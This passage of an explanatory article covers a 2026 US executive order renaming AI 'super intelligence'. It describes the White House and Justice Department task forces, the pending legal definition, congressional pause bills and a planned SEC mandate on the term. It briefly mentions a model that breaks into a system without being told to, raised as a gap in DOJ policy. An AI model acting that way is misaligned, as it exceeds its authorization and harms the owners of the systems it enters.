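They report directly to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. Their main task is to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its lead. The Associated Press reports that they will also consult consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Clayton is responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", a phrase quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The Force must report within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027.

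Trump's choice of an intelligence chief to lead the group is modest evidence that he is worried about espionage, cyberattacks or a foreign breakthrough. If he had seen AI only as an industry to promote, the commerce secretary would have been the more natural choice. Ferguson's place in the group is useful too, because his agency can act against companies that deceive the public about their safety measures. But the Force's name doesn't show how capable Trump thinks the threats will be, because under the order's definition an "SI-enabled threat" could be an attack by something like Astra or a phone scam that uses a simple voice-cloning program.

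By late November the Force had not publicly assessed what AI models could do. If Clayton publishes its report and describes particular abilities in it, the report will be a better guide to what officials believe than the Force's name.

The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum of October 13 and announced it on November 5. According to *The National Law Review*'s *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities, advise on legislation and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It also takes over the work of the department's Artificial Intelligence Task Force, which was less than a year old.

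The memorandum focuses on people who misuse AI: foreign governments, international criminal groups, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It says less about the problem named in the accord, a model that breaks into a system without being told to. Prosecutors could perhaps pursue the company that ran the model for "other unlawful conduct", but they would have to decide what the company knew and intended. The department's planned guidance on prosecutions could address this.

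### The definition due on November 28

Trump gave Kratsios until November 28 to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1" of the order. By late November there was no public sign that Kratsios had sent it, but he could have met the deadline privately, because the proposal goes to the president and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

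The simplest proposal would keep the present definition and change only the name. A definition limited to frontier systems would fit the order's opening section better, but existing laws could then cover fewer systems. Suppose an agency uses 50 systems covered by a law on AI, and only two rely on frontier models. If Congress replaced the old definition with the narrow one, the law would stop applying to the other 48, including any that decide who gets a benefit or a job interview.

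A narrow definition would also require officials to say what a system must be able to do, which Trump avoided in the order. If Kratsios proposed defining SI as AI that outperforms experts in most fields, the administration would have to say whether any existing model qualified. A standard like "amplifies human ingenuity" would avoid that question but be nearly useless to a court.

Only Congress can change the statute, and many of its members use "superintelligence" in its technical sense. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced companion bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, that would pause the development of models trained with more than 10^25 operations until the government had a review process. That threshold is a tenth of Biden's reporting threshold and low enough to include GPT-4. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. After the Democrats won both chambers in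 November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on superintelligence, a term that in the government's new usage also covers the clinic's appointment program.

Both bills were still in committee in November and will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and have little reason to write Trump's preferred name into law.

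### Who uses the new name

Federal agencies have mostly complied. NIST posted a notice that it was updating its communications, and Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke of "SI development" and "critical SI technologies" when he announced his task force. Wiley Rein warns that federal terms may come to differ from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. Anyone searching government records will need both terms to find documents from before and after September 2026.

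Most publications have refused to adopt the name "super intelligence", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, but it is unclear how many other executives will follow. On October 27, Trump complained that The Wall Street Journal still used "AI", and promised to ban that term from "all relevant documents, and everything else".

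After the elections, he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately explained how. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), SEC staff could issue guidance or question companies that keep writing "AI" in their filings, but a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could also challenge the rule under the First Amendment as compelled speech.

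The SEC plan could mislead investors if it went ahead. A company that sells appointment software might have to tell shareholders that its product uses "super intelligence", a term many of them would understand in the technical sense. The SEC normally tries to stop companies from exaggerating what their technology can do.
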